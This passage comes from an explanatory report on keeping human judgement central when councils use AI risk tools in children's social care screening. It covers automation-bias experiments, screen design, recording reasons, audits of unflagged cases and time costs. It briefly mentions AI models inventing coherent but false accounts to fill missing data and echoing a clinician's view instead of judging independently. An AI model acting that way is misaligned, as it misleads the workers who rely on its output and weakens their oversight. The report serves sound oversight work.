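Only *Working Together* and the professional standards make an individual responsible for deciding about a particular child, and neither covers the software that person uses. The rules that cover software place duties on organisations, and none of them requires a council to record who chose the threshold below which a child gets no flag. A manager chose the threshold used for Owen and every other child the council scored that year. A lower one could have turned Owen's band red, but the decision about him is recorded in the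 screening worker's name.

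## Working practices that keep the judgement with a person

A worker can own a judgement only if she makes it herself, and the design of her screen and forms affects whether she does. The six practices below might help, and they are listed in the order they would arise in a case. A practice is "tested" if an experiment compared people who used it with people who did not, though none of the experiments involved social care staff. It is "inferred" if researchers have tested something similar, and "untested" if only reasoning supports it.

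| Practice | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The worker records her own view before she sees the flag | Tested, with mixed results |
| The screen lists the records the software read and those it did not | Inferred |
| The screen has no green band or "low risk" label | Inferred |
| The worker gives reasons for agreeing with the software as well as for departing from it | Inferred |
| A named professional signs the decision | Inferred, from mixed results |
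| A second person reviews a sample of unflagged cases | Untested |

### Deciding before seeing the flag

Psychologists use the term *cognitive forcing* for a step that makes people think before they accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (*To Trust or to Think*, 2021) tested three such steps in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which high-carbohydrate ingredient to replace. A simulated AI picked out the right ingredient for 75 per cent of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Before seeing the suggestion, others had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds or click a button.

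When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice immediately followed it 64 per cent of the time and chose the right ingredient 8 per cent of the time. For people given a forcing step, those figures were 48 and 27 per cent. People with no AI chose correctly 49 per cent of the time on the same meals, so the forcing steps recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. The three steps did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that deciding first works better than a short delay. Participants who liked and trusted a design more also tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a staff satisfaction survey is a poor way to choose between designs.

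In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) imitated a public-sector tool more closely. They asked 150 people in Spain to read witness statements in three cases and rate how likely the defendant was to be guilty. In one case, the AI's assessment contradicted the statements. Among people who judged that case before seeing the assessment, 66.2 per cent were right, compared with 36.8 per cent of those who saw it first.

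But the people who judged first then saw the assessment and could confirm or change their answer. Only 43.2 per cent were right at that point, not significantly more than the 34.2 per cent in the group that saw the assessment from the start. If social workers behave similarly, a council should store the first view where nobody can overwrite it, and ask for a reason if the final decision differs. People also did worse without the AI when it was right. On the other two cases, 63.2 per cent of those who had seen the assessment were right both times, compared with 35.1 per cent of those still working alone.

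Professionals may behave differently. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) gave 19 veterinary radiologists 40 X-rays of dogs and a tool that showed its confidence in each of 33 possible findings. A red triangle appeared when the tool's confidence in a finding was 60 per cent or more. Eleven radiologists saw the tool's output immediately, and eight saw it only after making a provisional diagnosis. The study's results on either side of the 60 per cent threshold show how much the triangle mattered.

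| Findings the radiologists reported | Results shown immediately | Own view first |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence 55–59%, no triangle | 20% | 25% |
| Confidence 60–65%, triangle | 48% | 40% |

The radiologists who saw the results immediately were more than twice as likely to report a finding just above the threshold as one just below it. They also reported fewer of the findings just below it than the other group did, perhaps because the missing triangle reassured them. But that difference could easily be chance, and the two groups reported almost the same share of all unflagged findings (7 and 8 per cent). There is fairly good evidence that deciding first protects against a wrong flag, but much weaker evidence that it protects against a missing one.

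Deciding first can also make people stubborn. The radiologists who did so changed only 5 per cent of the diagnoses that differed from the tool's, although the tool was more accurate.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites the most worrying result, which comes from a task close to safeguarding. In an experiment with 373 participants, three forcing steps failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The failure was clearest among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

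An agency still has reason to ask for the worker's view before showing the tool's output at screening, where wrongly rejecting a referral may end its involvement. Douglas County's teams discussed each referral before they opened the score, though the trial there did not test that order against any other. If the tool is a language model, it should not receive the worker's view, because it may repeat that view and the worker could mistake the result for a second opinion. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) told a model to analyse medical cases independently before it considered the doctor's answers, but found signs that those answers influenced it anyway.

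### What the screen shows

For Owen, the screen could have shown "Searched: case notes and one earlier referral. Not searched: housing notes. Could not read: one scanned hospital letter." Without this list, his worker can't tell whether the system found nothing in a record or never searched it. CELCIS warns that AI may fail to detect that data is missing, or may fill the gap with a false but coherent story. The list should therefore come from the system's log of the files it opened, not from the language model.

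Experiments on explanations give indirect support. *AI Watchdog* reports that across five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, full explanations helped people reject wrong suggestions, and partial ones helped less. The tasks were finding the shortest route through a network and correcting short texts, where an answer is probably quick to check. A summary of a 60-page file is slow to check, but a link to the one letter the software could not read at least makes that letter easy to check. But if every case shows the same long list of unread records, workers will probably stop looking at it. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give language models, notes a similar "alert fatigue" among physicians.

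The closest test of a reassuring label comes from chest X-rays. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), five radiologists read the same 90 images four times, first without AI and then with results the researchers had made up. Four images showed cancers that the supposed AI labelled "Normal". The radiologists missed an estimated 2.7 per cent of these without AI, and between 20.7 and 33.0 per cent with the label. That is a large effect, but it comes from only 20 readings in each condition. The experiment also compared the label with no AI at all, so it cannot show that an AI that displays nothing when it finds no risk would be safer than one that displays a reassuring label.

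A label can also change how long people look. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on breast scans the AI had tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the others. Some of that difference is reasonable, because normal scans should be quicker to read. The researchers calculated that if nobody had read the tagged scans, the screening would still have found 16.7 per cent more cancers than screening in the control group did. A reassuring label may be defensible on a tool that misses very little, but the English risk models that missed about four in five children fell far short of that standard.

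The wording of an AI's advice also matters. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* describes an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 other people chose between medical and police help for someone in a mental health crisis. A biased AI led both groups to choose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men when it gave a recommendation, but not when it gave the same advice as a descriptive flag. This supports showing a worker "one earlier referral, rent arrears" without a recommendation to "screen out", the kind that Allegheny County's low-risk rule displays.

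The risk label should not stay at the top of a child's file either. *Suicide Risk Assessments* argues, without measuring the effect, that once clinicians have rated a patient, the rating can anchor every later contact. In social care, a "low" rating from March could similarly affect how a different worker hears a call in June.

### Reasons and a signature

Bernstein and colleagues also tested whether keeping an AI result on file affects radiologists' decisions. When the radiologists believed the result would be kept, they wrongly followed up 86.0 per cent of the healthy images that the AI called abnormal, compared with 80.5 per cent when they believed it would be deleted. The researchers suspect that agreeing with a recorded result feels legally safer. Deleting the result would be a bad solution in social care, because a later reviewer needs to know what the worker saw. Asking the worker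 for reasons whether she agrees or disagrees with the AI should make agreement less of a safe default.

Which question the form asks probably matters. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, found that prompts to examine the AI's assumptions reduced overreliance without adding mental effort. A case form could similarly ask what assumptions the decision rests on.

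These two invented entries concern Ruby, who is seven and has no flag. Both close the case.

> School reports Ruby tired and hungry. No risk flag. AI summary shows no other concerns. Low risk. No further action.

> School says Ruby has come in hungry three times this month and fell asleep in class on Tuesday. At 10.05, before opening the tool, I thought this was probably not neglect, but I needed to know who was at home in the mornings. The tool searched our notes, but not health or housing records, and raised no flag. I rang Ruby's mother, who started a 5 a.m. shift three weeks ago. Ruby's brother, 15, gets her up. The school says Ruby was fine before that and is happy to go home. I have not seen her or spoken to her brother. I am closing this because the problem is recent and has a likely cause, and she starts breakfast club on Monday. If she is still hungry or tired after a week there,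 the school will ring and I will visit. P. Nolan, social worker.

The first entry would fit almost any child without a flag. Nobody at the school could correct it, because it contains nothing about Ruby's life beyond what they had reported. The second includes several details they could correct. For example, a teacher can say if her brother has moved out, and the decision may change. The entry also records that nobody has seen Ruby, so a manager can decide whether that is acceptable.

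A language model could write the second entry as easily as the first, including the account of the phone calls. A manager who checks entries should therefore sometimes also check the call log and whether the system saved the first view before the tool opened. These checks partly answer a question that Lacey's contributors left open, which is how a record can show that the practitioner made the final judgement when AI helped with the draft.

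There is less evidence that the signature itself helps, since making people accountable reduced errors among students but not among airline pilots. The signer's experience may matter more. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers rated 63.3 per cent of harmless scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 23.3 per cent when the AI had wrongly flagged them. Very experienced readers rated 63.3 per cent as unremarkable both times. Each figure comes from only 30 readings, and the AI's errors were wrong flags, not missing ones. Still, an agency that leaves screening to its newest staff should not assume that their signatures protect people as well as an experienced colleague's would.

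### An audit of unflagged cases

Each of these practices concerns one worker and one child, and a worker may not notice if she becomes less careful about unflagged children. Somebody has to read a random sample of unflagged cases in full to find out what the tool and its users are missing.

In the illustrative council, 8.4 per cent of unflagged children come to harm. A perfect review of 100 unflagged cases would find about eight such children. The chance of finding none is 0.916 to the power of 100, or about 0.02 per cent. If an audit of this size found none, the council should suspect that the review had missed cases before it credited the tool.

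If the true rate were 1 per cent, a perfect review of 100 cases would find nothing 37 per cent of the time. Finding none in 100 cases therefore doesn't rule out a rate of 1 per cent. By the 3/*n* rule, finding none in 300 cases puts the rate below about 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

Reviewers will miss some harm because it leaves no trace in the file. If they recognise only half of the harmed children, an audit of 300 files that finds no harm shows only that the rate of harm is below about 2 per cent. A phone call to the school would reveal some of what the file leaves out, but it would take more time and be somewhat intrusive.

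A colleague from a team without the council's tool would be a better reviewer than someone who uses it every day and may have learned to overlook the same things it does. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), people sorted simulated tissue samples with an AI that always got one kind of sample wrong, and they kept making its mistakes when they later worked without it. The reviewer should read each file before she sees the flag or the original decision. The council should also mix in some flagged cases, so that she can't assume every file is unflagged.

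Councils have no agreed standard for auditing AI outputs, and Lacey's contributors asked how much audit those outputs need. Social Finance's *Facilitating the national conversation on AI in children's social care* (2026), which reports on discussions with hundreds of practitioners and managers, concludes that quality assurance needs rethinking now that AI is "also in the loop".

### Whether investigations of unflagged children fell

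The most important check for false reassurance is whether workers investigate fewer unflagged children once they have the tool. To make the comparison, the council needs to know which children the tool would have left unflagged in the year before it arrived. It can find out by running the model on that year's referrals, using only the information available on the day of each call.

Suppose 950 children would have had no flag in the year before the tool, and workers investigated 360 of them, or 38 per cent. The next year another 950 have no flag, and workers investigate 310, or 33 per cent. If nothing had changed, chance would produce a difference that large only about 2 per cent of the time. One year of records before the tool and one year after are enough to detect this fall, whereas a trial would need about 17,000 referrals to detect the break-even fall among harmed children. The check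 is easier because it counts every unflagged child, and the council doesn't have to know who was harmed.

For the same reason, it can't show that the fall did any harm. The 50 families may have been spared unnecessary visits. Workload is another possible cause of the fall, as it probably was in Allegheny County. But if investigations of flagged children rose only from 40 to 45, extra work on them is unlikely to explain 50 fewer investigations elsewhere. In that case, the council should draw more of its audit sample from unflagged referrals that workers closed, and look at those children first.

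A budget cut or a new manager could also lower the investigation rate. Hiding the flags for a random tenth of families would allow a comparison over the same months, but a council this size would need several years to detect a change of five percentage points that way. In the meantime, it can compare how many documents workers open and how many calls they make before closing an unflagged referral, because those numbers may fall before the investigation rate does.

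### The objection about time

Councils buy these tools largely to save time, and a manager could reasonably object that such practices take up that time again. Deciding before seeing the AI's output seems to add little time. Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference, with a median of 152 seconds an image for radiologists who decided first and 139 for the others. Everett and colleagues tested 70 doctors and found that those who decided first averaged 688 seconds a case, while those who saw the AI first averaged 631. After they excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions, the gap widened to 92 seconds and became statistically significant. The doctors who decided first scored 82 per cent and the others 85, which was not a significant difference.

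An extra 92 seconds on each of 1,000 referrals would add about 26 hours a year. Auditing 300 files would take far longer, 200 hours if a reviewer needs 40 minutes for each file. North Yorkshire's search tool saved almost three minutes when a worker looked for a safety plan. A council would have to make that saving nearly five times on every referral to recover the combined 226 hours. An audit of 100 files would take only 67 hours and would almost certainly expose a tool as weak as the one in the example.

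Time pressure makes the objection harder to dismiss. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), showing people the AI's advice first became significantly faster than showing it afterwards when they had to hurry. But *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, suggests that AI advice influences people more under time pressure. The busiest screening teams would therefore save the most time by skipping the step, but they may also need it most.

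The promised time saving may not exist. In *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection*, AI assistance raised a junior radiologist's median reading time from 107 to 122 seconds and a senior colleague's from 89 to 103. Lacey's contributors also pointed out that time savings are easier to demonstrate than effects on people's lives, so evaluators are likely to count the 200 hours of audit but overlook the child it found.

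Some of these practices need almost no staff time. A supplier can remove the green band and add a list of unread records in one update for every worker. The other practices take staff hours. Before it buys the tool, a council can include in its business case the time workers need to decide before seeing the flag and the time the audit needs, then check whether any saving is left.
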